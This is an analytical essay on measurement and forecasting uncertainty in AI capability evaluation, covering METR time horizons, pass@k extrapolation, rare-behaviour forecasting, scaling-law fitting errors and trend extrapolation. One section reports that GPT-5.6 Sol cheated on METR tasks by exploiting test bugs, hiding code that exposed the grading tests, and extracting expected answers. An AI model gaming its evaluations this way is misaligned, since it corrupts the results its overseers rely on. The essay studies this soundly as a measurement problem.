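Nguyen and Fithian used METR's shared-slope curve as their baseline because it had predicted best. Their own flexible curve, fitted to all 26 AI models at once, showed difficulty hardly rising between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. METR had also tried flexible curves in its audit, but it fitted a separate one to each model, which left each curve with far less data.

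They built two versions. The simpler one replaces ln t in METR's equation with a flexible function of ln t that can only rise. The other uses item response theory and gives each task a difficulty of its own:

difficulty of a task = f(human time) + effect of its family + effect of the task itself.

This version also allows for correlation between an AI model's runs on the same task. If runs were independent given a task's length, about 60% of the sets of runs by one model on one task should have been all successes or all failures, but in METR's data 83% were. Eight runs on a task therefore provide much less information than eight independent results, and the fit gives them less weight.

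Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups, predicted each group from the other four, and scored the predictions in twelve ways. Both versions beat the baseline on all twelve. For most individual AI models the difference was too small to separate from chance, and the gain came largely from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The new horizon estimates for some of those models fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. The model-form error was therefore larger than the bootstrap covered, even though METR has plenty of tasks in that range.

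For the strongest AI models, the three curves nearly coincide, so the refit barely changes Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon. It also gives no assurance about tasks longer than those in the data.

Nguyen and Fithian's analysis raises a doubt about what METR's chart measures. They plotted each AI model's ability value, which does not depend on the conversion into human time. After rescaling, these values matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), better than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons did. METR's numbers therefore seem to track ability well, but Nguyen and Fithian argue that the numbers should not be called time horizons if difficulty does not rise steadily with human time. In that case, a reader may trust the order and rough spacing of the AI models on the chart more than the hours on its axis.

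The other reanalysis, by ErnestScribbler, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR averages only the successful attempts at a task, so a person who gave up after six hours doesn't affect its estimated length. METR's noise correction lowers the horizons instead. If the two corrections multiply, Opus 4.6 would have 82% to 94% of its published horizon, or 10 to 11 hours. Nobody has fitted both together, so this is only a rough indication that the known biases in human times don't all shift the horizons in the same direction.

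Ordinary uncertainty in the human times matters less. It widened ErnestScribbler's intervals by only 14%, equivalent to about 30% more variance, because independent errors on many tasks largely cancel. An error shared by all tasks does not cancel, which is why the factor of 2.3 is much larger. Such an error would arise, for instance, if METR's experts were consistently faster than the workers a reader has in mind.

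His doubling times barely changed, but he names one bias he could not test. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the measured lengths of those tasks would be too short relative to those of easier ones, which would also make the growth rate wrong. He has asked METR for the data. AI wrote nearly all the code for the reanalysis, so someone should check it independently before anyone relies on the exact figures.

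### Past the hardest tasks

To locate the 50% point, an evaluator needs tasks that the AI model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. METR's suite has no tasks longer than about 30 hours. With a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, the curve still predicts 37% success at 30 hours, so most of the part below 50% lies beyond the data.

Once an AI model succeeds more than half the time on even the longest tasks, the curve still returns a number, which now depends entirely on how the success rate falls over shorter ones. Suppose an AI model solves 90% of one-hour tasks. The line through that point and its success rate at 16 hours then gives these horizons:

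| Success rate on 16-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 70% | 91 hours |
| 75% | 256 hours |
| 80% | 1,830 hours |

METR had five tasks of 16 hours or more. Solving one more of them raises the success rate on those five by 20 percentage points, so the data are too coarse to distinguish between horizons in this range. If an AI model solves every task, the estimated horizon has no finite value, because a longer horizon always fits better.

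METR lists the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours" because it does not trust its scale beyond that point. The figure is not a statistical lower bound. The 95% interval began at 8.5 hours, so a lower bound based on that interval would have been "at least 8.5 hours", and sampling error alone could have produced an estimate above 16 hours for an AI model whose true horizon was 10 hours.

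Another reason the measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed is that the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the tests it would be graded on, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

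| Scoring of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The interval in each of the first two rows excludes the other row's estimate. These intervals reflect sampling error under a single rule and don't account for the choice between rules.

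The data can't settle that choice, because a run in which an AI model cheats does not show whether it could have done the task honestly. Scoring the run as a failure assumes that it could not have, and scoring it as a success assumes that it could. Discarding the run assumes that the model would have done as well on that task as on similar ones where it did not cheat. Discarding these runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR called none of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading AI models.

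### When to give a bound or no estimate

An interval is useful when the suite contains tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon and most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks and runs were sampled. METR's estimates for AI models with horizons of an hour or two mostly met these conditions.

If an AI model solves nearly all the hard tasks, the data support only a lower bound on its horizon, which can be calculated without the curve. Suppose an AI model solves all five tasks of 16 hours or more, and they are a fair sample of such tasks. If its success rate on such tasks were 50% or less, this would happen at most 3.1% of the time (0.5⁵). The evaluator can then say with 95% confidence that the 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, assuming only that the success rate does not rise with task length and that the recorded lengths are right. If the model solved only four of the five, the same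 calculation would give 19%, which is too high for 95% confidence. An upper end of 55 or 66 hours, by contrast, comes mostly from the assumed shape of the curve.

A practical drawback of bounds is that people plot them as points. Showing "at least 16 hours" as a dot at 16 makes the test's limit look like the AI model's limit, and a trend line through several such dots will bend downward for that reason alone.

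There is a case for giving no time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other ways of scoring the same runs move the estimate far outside the standard rule's interval of 5 to 40 hours, so printing that interval alone would suggest more precision than METR has. But without an estimate, readers will make their own guesses, which will probably be worse than METR's. METR published all three results and said it did not consider any of them a measurement, which is better than publishing nothing. The number of cheating runs and the success rates on tasks of each length, scored under each rule, would be more useful still to most readers. Those are direct observations, and they stay meaningful even when the horizon is outside the range of task lengths in the suite. Nguyen and Fithian's charts of estimated success at fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, have much the same advantage.

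### The longer tasks of November 2026

Fixing a suite that has become too easy requires harder tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), written by a METR employee in the spring, expresses doubt that the employee's colleagues could create enough similar software tasks to measure true horizons through the end of the year.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of measurements that METR published on 20 November. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A forty-hour week is longer than any task in the old suite, so an estimate of that length from the old suite could only have been extrapolated. With longer tasks, METR can observe successes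 and failures at that length.

The new tasks shift some of the uncertainty to the human completion times. Newsroom America describes them as "estimated to take humans far longer" than the old ones, and few people are likely to spend several weeks on a timed attempt. By METR's March figures, an estimated length has an error of 1.05 on the logarithmic scale, compared with 0.39 for a length based on four successful attempts. An interval calculated as if the estimates were exact would therefore leave out more uncertainty than it did for the old suite.

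Difficulty may also grow with time differently on longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect the nearly straight relation on the old tasks to continue beyond them, and they warn that a straight-line fit would not reveal a change. Kinniment and colleagues include appendices on time horizon diagnostics and on estimating difficulty, and they also fit a separate statistical model for a capability index, the MCI. An ability scale of that kind can rank AI models without converting difficulty into hours, so a bend in the relation would distort it less. However, as with any index, its points don't show which tasks an AI model can do.

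METR also added tasks that depend on judgment. In one, AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs useful. In another, AI models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. If there had been 20 evaluation designs, for example, finding none useful would still have been compatible with a true rate of useful designs as high as 14%.

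## Predicting results that were not measured

Developers often release an AI model before anyone has run the tests that interest readers. METR's evaluations take a long time, and some tests are impossible, such as sending a model a billion requests before its release or testing a model that does not exist yet. Forecasters then predict the missing results from the ones they have. The standard error of the measured scores adds to the error of the prediction, but it is usually a minor part of the total.

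### From one measure to another

In February 2026, shortly after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, a forecaster tried to predict their METR time horizons from the ECI. Some recent AI models had scores only on benchmarks that the index lacked, so the forecaster added four (SWE-bench Pro, ARC-AGI-2, GDPval-AA and Terminal-Bench 2.0) and refitted the index on ten benchmarks of agentic work or hard reasoning. To convert index values into hours, the forecaster used a weighted regression of the logarithm of METR's horizon on this index across eight AI models from 2025.

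The line put GPT-5.3 Codex close to 8.7 hours, the average guess in a poll of the forecaster's followers. It put Opus 4.6 far above the poll's average of 7.9 hours, largely because of its ARC-AGI-2 score. On the one benchmark where both models had scores, Codex was slightly ahead, with 65% against 63%. The forecaster suspected that both companies had published their most flattering results, and guessed 8.25 hours for Codex and 8.7 for Opus 4.6.

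Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores. In the refitted index, ARC-AGI-2 became easier and SWE-bench Pro harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead with 11 hours. Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although neither of those two models had any new results. Their order changed because the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks changed, so an interval based only on the two models' own scores would not have covered it.

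The forecaster's guesses had no intervals. The guess of 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 was below METR's later estimate of 12 hours but inside that estimate's interval of 5 to 66 hours. A guess of 6 or 60 hours would also have been inside it, so the comparison is a weak test of the method.

METR's wide interval also matters for predicting what METR will publish. It corresponds to a standard error of about 0.66 on the logarithmic scale, so even a forecaster who knew the true horizon exactly would need to allow for a factor of about 3.6 in either direction. The scatter of older AI models around a regression line understates this noise, because METR could measure their shorter horizons more precisely.

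The error in the index is small by comparison. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.1, with a 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At that rate, the time horizons at the two ends of o3's interval differ by a factor of only about 1.6. A forecaster also has to include the error in the slope and the scatter around the line, which made up most of the variance in the earlier 4-hour example, and the errors in benchmark difficulty and METR's measurement. Selective publication of scores adds a bias that standard errors don't include.

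Two estimates of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities disagree even after accounting for their stated uncertainty. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* pooled several cyber tests and placed the model 0.75 months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90th percentile of 2.6 months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) placed it about 7 months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

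Epoch used about fifteen benchmarks, including new ones on which scores were not close to the maximum, and had results for the stronger checkpoint that Anthropic released to its partners in April. Some of the earlier comparisons used a weaker checkpoint. Each interval covers the uncertainty within one choice of benchmarks and checkpoint, but not the difference between the two choices.

Leaving out one input at a time gives some idea of that missing error. Point Estimate separately estimated Mythos Preview's general ECI at 160.35 using Epoch's benchmarks, and at 161.5 after replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro and adding a few other benchmarks. Removing SWE-bench Pro lowered the second figure by 0.9 points. Converting from Anthropic's version of the index gave 161. These estimates are close, but they use many of the same test results and so share some of their errors.

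### From a few attempts to many

A rare success or failure becomes likely if users try often enough. The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For an item that the AI model solves with probability p in one attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its items. If an evaluator has made b attempts at an item and s succeeded, an unbiased estimate is

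1 − C(b − s, k) / C(b, k),

where C(b, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of b. The formula gives the share of those choices that include at least one success. It needs b to be at least as large as k, so with ten attempts per item, any figure for pass@1000 is an extrapolated estimate.

Suppose an AI model makes ten attempts at each of 100 items. It solves 60 of them at least once and fails every attempt at the other 40. It will solve almost all of the 60 within 1,000 attempts, so the total solved by then depends on the other 40. The table assumes that all 40 have the same success rate.

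| Success rate on the 40 items | Chance that all 400 attempts at them fail | pass@1000 for the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96% | 64% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 67% | 85% |
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 100% |

The 400 failures make the last row implausible, but they hardly distinguish between the first three, where pass@1000 ranges from 60% to 85%. More attempts at the 60 easier items would not help distinguish between them.

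A common shortcut is to plot pass@k for small k on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. The resulting prediction can be badly wrong if the curve has a slowly falling part that isn't visible at small k. Suppose the share of items unsolved after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1. A straight line through the values at one and ten attempts predicts that 0.5% of items will remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the formula gives 5.1%, about ten times as many.

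Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out another problem with this shortcut. The values for different k all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and their variances differ as well. A regression that ignores this will also give the wrong standard error.

Their own method estimates how difficulty varies across items. It treats each item's p as a draw from a beta distribution with parameters α and β, so that the number of successes on an item follows a beta-binomial distribution. The analyst finds the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. The predicted share of unsolved items is then

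B(α, β + k) / B(α, β), which for large k is roughly a constant times k^(−α),

where B is the beta function. The parameter α describes how many items have success rates close to zero. If the fitted α is 0.05 too high, the predicted share of unsolved items at k = 1,000 is about 30% too low.

Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems, taken from sets of programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests. They applied each method to a small part of the data and compared its predictions with the full record, for k between 10 and 1,000. The beta-binomial predictions came closest across AI models and data sets. Straight-line regression often predicted success rates above 100%, and an older method based on a beta distribution consistently predicted too few successes at large k.

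The comparison used mean squared error, which measures how close the predictions were but not whether an interval around them would have contained the true value. Two assumptions could also fail outside the test. The first is that every item has some chance of success, which follows from using a beta distribution and makes the predicted pass@k approach 100% as the number of attempts grows. If a tenth of the items are impossible for the AI model, the true figure cannot exceed 90%. The second is that attempts are independent, which is false if somebody learns from each failure and so makes later attempts more likely to succeed.

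Evaluators can reduce the error by choosing how many attempts to make on each item. Kazdan and colleagues always sample next from the items with the fewest successes so far. In a simplified version of the problem, they show that the ideal number of attempts on an item is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k − 1)), where p is the AI model's chance of solving it in one attempt. This is largest at p = 1/(2k), so for pass@1000, the items that should get the most attempts are those the model solves about once in 2,000 tries. Sampling from the items with the fewest successes clearly helped on some simulated data, but its separate effect was hard to detect on the real data sets.

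#### Extreme values

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, consider many different queries instead of many attempts at the same item. Every query has some probability p of producing an unwanted answer, and the risk in a large deployment comes mostly from the few queries with the highest p. Extreme value theory describes how the largest values in a sample grow with its size. The method converts each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and assumes that for the riskiest queries

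ln(1/n) = aψ + b,

where ψ is the score that one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend the line to larger n.

Even the most efficient estimate of the slope from ten extreme values has a relative standard error of about a third. Suppose the riskiest query in 1,000 has a probability of one in a million, and the fitted line predicts about 1 in 6,000 for the riskiest in 100,000. The slope's error alone would give a 95% range for that prediction from about 1 in 130,000 to 1 in 650.

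Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability, among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, that a model would answer a request it ought to refuse. Across four AI models, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. This share rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to predict for a deployment of 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a method that assumed a log-normal distribution.

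If the 72% and the 1.7 refer to the same forecasts, the unsuccessful 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, because the successful 72% can contribute at most 0.72 to the overall average. Errors were much smaller for larger probabilities. When Jones and colleagues estimated the probability of any useful answer by repeated sampling, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude.

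The predictions were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. They were therefore biased towards overestimation, which is safer than underestimation. Jones and colleagues also predicted how often queries exceed a given level of risk. Averaging those forecasts over many random evaluation sets halved the error, which suggests that much of it comes from the particular queries in each set. A bootstrap could estimate that part of the error.

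Jones and colleagues left uncertainty estimates to later work and assumed that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the evaluation queries. A standard error for the slope would not account for changes in what users ask, which may cause more error in an actual deployment than uncertainty in the slope does.

### From small systems to large ones

Developers use scaling laws to predict how an AI model will perform before they pay to train it. A scaling law is an equation fitted to the results of smaller training runs. The best-known one comes from a 2022 paper on Chinchilla, a language model from Google's DeepMind, and predicts the loss, which measures how badly an AI model predicts text:

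loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the AI model), and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. The analyst fits the other five values. The ratio a = β/(α + β) determines how a developer should divide a growing computing budget between a larger model and more data.

The Chinchilla paper gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for a. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart, refitted the equation, and estimated a at 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018. An interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the original team probably made fewer than 500.

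The interval was too narrow because the original team had set the fitting program to average the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. This made the numbers small enough to meet the program's condition for stopping before the fit was finished. A bootstrap measures sampling error only if each repeat can reach its own solution, but the program stopped early in every repeat, so the fitted values hardly moved from their starting points. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirmed the correction with a more precise reading of the chart, which gave an interval about 0.045 wide. It also reproduced the narrow interval by starting every bootstrap fit from the same finished solution.

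The faulty fit's errors are hard to notice within the range of the data and grow larger beyond it. The table shows what the two fitted equations predict for AI models with 20 training tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss, original fit | Loss, refit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.531 | 2.530 | under 0.001 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.921 | 1.974 | 0.053 |
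| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.806 | 1.886 | 0.080 |

The original training runs used models with up to about 16 billion parameters, so the second and third rows are extrapolated. Even rounding affects estimates this far outside the measured range. The paper printed β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which inflates the data term by 13% for an AI model trained on 100 billion tokens.

Predicting a benchmark score requires a second curve, from loss to score, and small errors in loss can become large errors in the score. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 20% to 80% along an S-curve as the loss falls by 0.2. An error of 0.053 in the loss would then change a predicted score from 50% to 68%. The second curve also has its own fitting error, and its position is hard to estimate if all the smaller AI models score near the bottom of the benchmark.

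A published interval for a scaling exponent cannot serve as an interval for a predicted score. To get an interval for the score, the forecaster has to carry the joint error in all the fitted values through to the predicted loss, then through the curve that converts loss to score, and add the scatter of individual AI models around that curve. The result still does not cover the possibility that the scaling law or the loss-to-score curve has the wrong shape at larger scales, which only results from larger systems can test.

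### From benchmark tasks to real work

Time horizons are expressed in hours of human labour, which makes it easy to apply a benchmark result to work outside the benchmark. In November 2026, Naam compared horizons extrapolated from the ECI with data on how agents performed inside two AI companies. In the company data, he found a horizon at an 80% success rate of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The extrapolated horizons were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

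A factor of 33 is equivalent to an error of 25 ECI points under the rule of five points per doubling. That is more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and about eight times the full width of o3's interval, so no plausible error in the index could explain the gap.

Extrapolating beyond METR's measurements does not explain most of the gap either. Naam reads an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview off METR's chart, which is already 15 times the OpenAI figure. However, Mythos Preview dates from early 2026, while the OpenAI data end in October.

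The gap appears smaller at a 50% success rate than at 80%. According to OpenAI, the estimated success of its agents rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Placing each group at its geometric midpoint and drawing METR's curve through the October figures gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, close to Naam's, and a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. METR's 50% horizon for Mythos Preview, "at least 16 hours", is at least 7 times as long.

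Failures unrelated to task length, such as those caused by unclear instructions or broken tools, shorten 80% horizons much more than 50% horizons. If 15% of tasks fail this way, then with the slope from the OpenAI figures, the 50% horizon shrinks by a factor of 1.7 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 8. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for tool errors, and says that his overall conclusions hardly depend on the size of the adjustment.

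METR never claimed that its time horizons carry over directly to real work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) says it is unclear how the measured gains correspond to real-world impact, and notes that the AI agents of the time could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones. Software can score METR's tasks automatically, they involve no other agents, few of them require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. All of these differences probably make the tasks easier than comparable real work. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. This goes too far as a verdict on the benchmark in general, because the benchmark can rank AI models even if its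 time horizons don't carry over to real work.

The best defence of the benchmark is that METR and the companies may base task length on different people. METR's times come from generally skilled people, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. If the companies' estimates assume such an expert, a task that METR counts as ten hours could count as one hour for the companies. The full factor of ten would reduce the gaps from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. Naam correctly replies that the gaps exceed ten, but the difference in whose hours are counted could still explain most of the discrepancy.

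The company data also have a selection problem. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The success rate could also understate the agents' improvement if researchers give better agents harder tasks of the same length. METR gives every AI model the same tasks, which is an advantage when comparing models.

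Other evidence suggests that benchmark gains carry over to real research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi cites a study of Anthropic in which METR attributed most of a roughly twofold acceleration in capabilities to AI doing research. The study doesn't contradict Naam's short horizons, because a company can speed up considerably with agents that fail many long tasks, as long as checking their work takes less effort than doing it.

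A forecaster who wants a horizon for real work has to divide the benchmark horizon by a transfer factor and include the uncertainty in that factor. Suppose a forecaster makes a Type B judgement that the benchmark overstates 50% horizons by between 2 and 20 times, as a 95% range. On the logarithmic scale, this range has a standard error of 0.59, which combines in quadrature with the 0.55 of the earlier 4-hour prediction. The estimated horizon is then 38 minutes, with a 95% range from 8 minutes to 3 hours.

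### Hiding known results

A forecaster can test all four kinds of prediction by hiding some known results, predicting them from the rest, and counting how often the stated intervals contain them. If 95% intervals contain the hidden results only 60% of the time, they are too narrow, whatever formula produced them.

Survey researchers have used this test on a method that estimates the size of hidden populations, such as drug users, by asking people how many members of each group they know. *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method* (2014) applied it to groups of known size. The bootstrap intervals contained the true size for 3.4% of the groups in the United States, 9.1% in Rwanda and 15.0% in Curitiba, Brazil, even though they were wider than those from the procedure then in use. The intervals accounted for error from sampling respondents, but most of the error evidently had other sources.

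The fit must not use the hidden results. The February forecaster's line matched the horizons of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 very well, but both AI models were used to fit it, and the weighting favoured the strongest models. A proper test would remove one model, refit both the index and the line, and then predict that model's horizon. Since the aim is to predict stronger models, the forecaster should hide the strongest ones. Hiding a model from the middle of the range tests only interpolation. For the same reason, a test of a scaling law should hide the largest training runs, and a test of pass@k should hide the later attempts, as Kazdan and colleagues did.

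With only eight AI models, the true coverage could be as low as 69% even if all eight intervals contained the hidden values (0.05^(1/8), the one-sided 95% confidence limit). The test can still expose large errors, because accurate 95% intervals would miss three or more of eight independent results less than 1% of the time. The eight results share benchmarks and are not fully independent, so both conclusions are weaker than these figures suggest.

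An evaluator can also use the recorded errors to set the interval. In the tests by Jones and colleagues, a band of a factor of ten around each forecast contained the true value 72% of the time, so it could serve as an approximate 72% interval for similar forecasts. A 95% interval of this kind requires at least 19 comparable hidden results. With eight, the largest error gives an interval that would contain a ninth result 89% of the time, provided that the ninth AI model resembles the others, which a much stronger model may not.

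There are still too few results on transfer to real work to hold some out and test predictions against them. Naam's two companies give similar factors of 33 and 41, but both comparisons depend on the same conversion from ECI to hours, so any error in that conversion affects both. Results vary much more between different kinds of work inside one company. OpenAI's success rates were 79% for monitoring training runs and 35% for launching them. The average of the two, 57%, would have been a poor prediction of the 25% success rate for writing code that serves AI models.

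## Extending a trend and claiming an acceleration

Analysts usually forecast AI capability by plotting each model's score against its release date, fitting a straight line and extending the line to a later date. For time horizons, they first take the base-2 logarithm of each horizon, so that steady doubling appears as a straight line whose slope is the number of doublings per day.

### The prediction error of a fitted line

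If the points scatter randomly around a straight line, the variance of a prediction for a new AI model released on date x₀ is

s²(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Sxx).

Here n is the number of AI models in the fit, x̄ is their average release date, and s is the standard deviation of the points around the line. Sxx is the sum of the squared distances between the release dates and x̄.

The 1 in the bracket accounts for the new AI model's own distance from the line, which more data on older models cannot reduce. The 1/n accounts for the error in the line's height at the average date. The last term accounts for the error in the slope, and it is zero at the average date and grows with the square of the distance from that date. An analyst who wants an interval for the trend itself, rather than for the next AI model, drops the 1.

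In an invented example, 11 AI models, the same number as the record-setters in METR's January 2026 update, are released 90 days apart. The fitted doubling time is 131 days, and s is half a doubling, so a typical point is above or below the fitted line by a factor of 1.4.

| Date of the forecast | Terms in the bracket | Standard error, in doublings | 95% range around the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
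| Average date of the data | 1 + 0.09 + 0 | 0.52 | factor of 2.3 either way |
| One year after the last AI model | 1 + 0.09 + 0.75 | 0.68 | factor of 2.9 either way |
| Two years after the last AI model | 1 + 0.09 + 1.56 | 0.81 | factor of 3.6 either way |

An error of a factor of 3.6 either way seems tolerable when the line itself rises by a factor of 48 over those two years, but the formula depends on three assumptions that are doubtful for AI models.

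### What the formula leaves out

Each plotted time horizon is an estimate. Independent errors of similar size would matter little, because they increase the scatter s, so the interval already reflects them. METR's errors differ in size and are correlated. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.54 doublings. The interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 corresponds to 0.95 doublings, yet an ordinary fit gives both points the same weight. The AI models also attempt the same tasks, so a set of tasks that suits one model will often suit the next. METR's interval for the doubling time accounts for this overlap, because METR redraws the tasks and recalculates the whole trend.

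A second omission is selection bias. METR fits its trend to AI models that were the best so far when they came out, and a model is more likely to qualify if luck has raised its estimate. Suppose three equally capable models appear together and their estimates have independent standard errors of 0.54 doublings. The highest estimate will be 0.46 doublings too high on average. If this bias stayed constant, it would raise the whole line without changing its slope. But with ten models, the highest estimate would be 0.83 doublings too high on average, so the trend gets slightly steeper as more companies compete for the record. The extra 0.37 doublings could matter a good deal in a claim about the last few months, though they hardly matter in a three-year trend with more than eight doublings.

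Finally, the trend may bend. The formula for the prediction error assumes that the trend stays linear, and the 11 points contain no information about whether it will.

### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

If all of METR's human times were too long by a factor of 2, every time horizon would be too long by the same factor, and every point on the logarithmic chart would sit one doubling too high. The slope would stay the same because the distances between the points would not change. This is why doubling times barely changed in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis even when a shared error shifted all the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

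The level still matters when forecasting a date. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 131 days per doubling it shifts the date when AI models reach a given task length by 157 days.

An error that grows with task length does change the slope. Suppose that

recorded time = c × (true time)^γ.

On a log scale, c shifts the line by a constant and γ multiplies its slope. If the recorded times are right for one-minute tasks but gradually rise to twice the true time for tasks recorded as 16 hours, that range spans 9.9 recorded doublings but only 8.9 true ones. γ is then about 1.11, and a measured doubling time of 131 days would correspond to a true one of 146 days.

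METR had little evidence to rule out such an error. In January, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimated times for the rest.

METR's change of tasks that month also made the trend steeper. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The gap between them grew from 4.0 doublings to 5.9, although neither AI model had changed. The estimated doubling time across all AI models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new value is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR points out that this interval describes what an entirely new set of tasks might give. The two sets share most of their tasks, so their results should have been closer than that interval allows.

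### From 12 hours to a working month

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Getting from one to the other takes

log₂(167 / 12) = 3.8 doublings.

The time 3.8 doublings take depends on which past AI models the analyst includes in the trend. The table uses METR's January doubling times and counts the days from the release of Opus 4.6.

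| Data used | Doubling time (95% interval) | Days to a working month | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223, older tasks) | 745 (616 to 847) | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 498 (407 to 612) | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days (none given) | 338 | January 2027 |

The three answers span 407 days. The interval for the middle row spans 205 days and contains neither of the other two answers, so a forecaster who published only that row with its interval would leave out the larger source of disagreement.

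METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, on its longer tasks of November 2026. At that rate, models would reach the working month 418 days after Opus 4.6, which is between the January figures for 2023 and 2024. The comparison is not a clean test of either figure, because the tasks had changed again.

All these dates are also extrapolated from a single noisy estimate, the horizon of Opus 4.6. If its true horizon was 5 hours, the working month is 5.1 doublings away, and if it was 66 hours, the working month is 1.3 doublings away. At 131 days per doubling, that is between 175 and 663 days. Starting from the fitted line's value instead of the latest point reduces this error, because the line averages over many AI models. The same noise makes the newest point weak evidence that the trend has accelerated. Opus 4.6 lay above the earlier trend, but Lee concluded in April that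 nobody could yet say whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

### Choosing the window

Fitting a trend over a long window gives a precise slope but assumes that the rate stayed constant throughout. A short window can follow a change of pace, but it estimates the slope much less precisely. The standard error of the slope is s/√Sxx, and with evenly spaced releases Sxx grows roughly with the cube of the number of points, so halving the window almost triples the standard error.

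In the invented example, all 11 AI models give a 95% interval of 113 to 155 days for the doubling time. The last six, with the same slope and scatter, give 88 to 253 days. With six points, one could hardly distinguish METR's fastest January figure from its slowest. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR's first report, in 2025, had already suggested a doubling every three to five months from 2024 onwards, based on six data points. Later figures supported that suggestion, but six points were too few to establish it at the time.

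Choosing the window after looking at the chart adds another error. The usual test for a change of slope assumes that the analyst chose the date of the change in advance. An analyst who tries every date and keeps the most striking one will find statistically significant changes in a steady trend far more than 5% of the time. Economists have calculated that correcting for this raises the threshold for the test statistic from 3.84 to between 8 and 9 in the simplest large-sample case.

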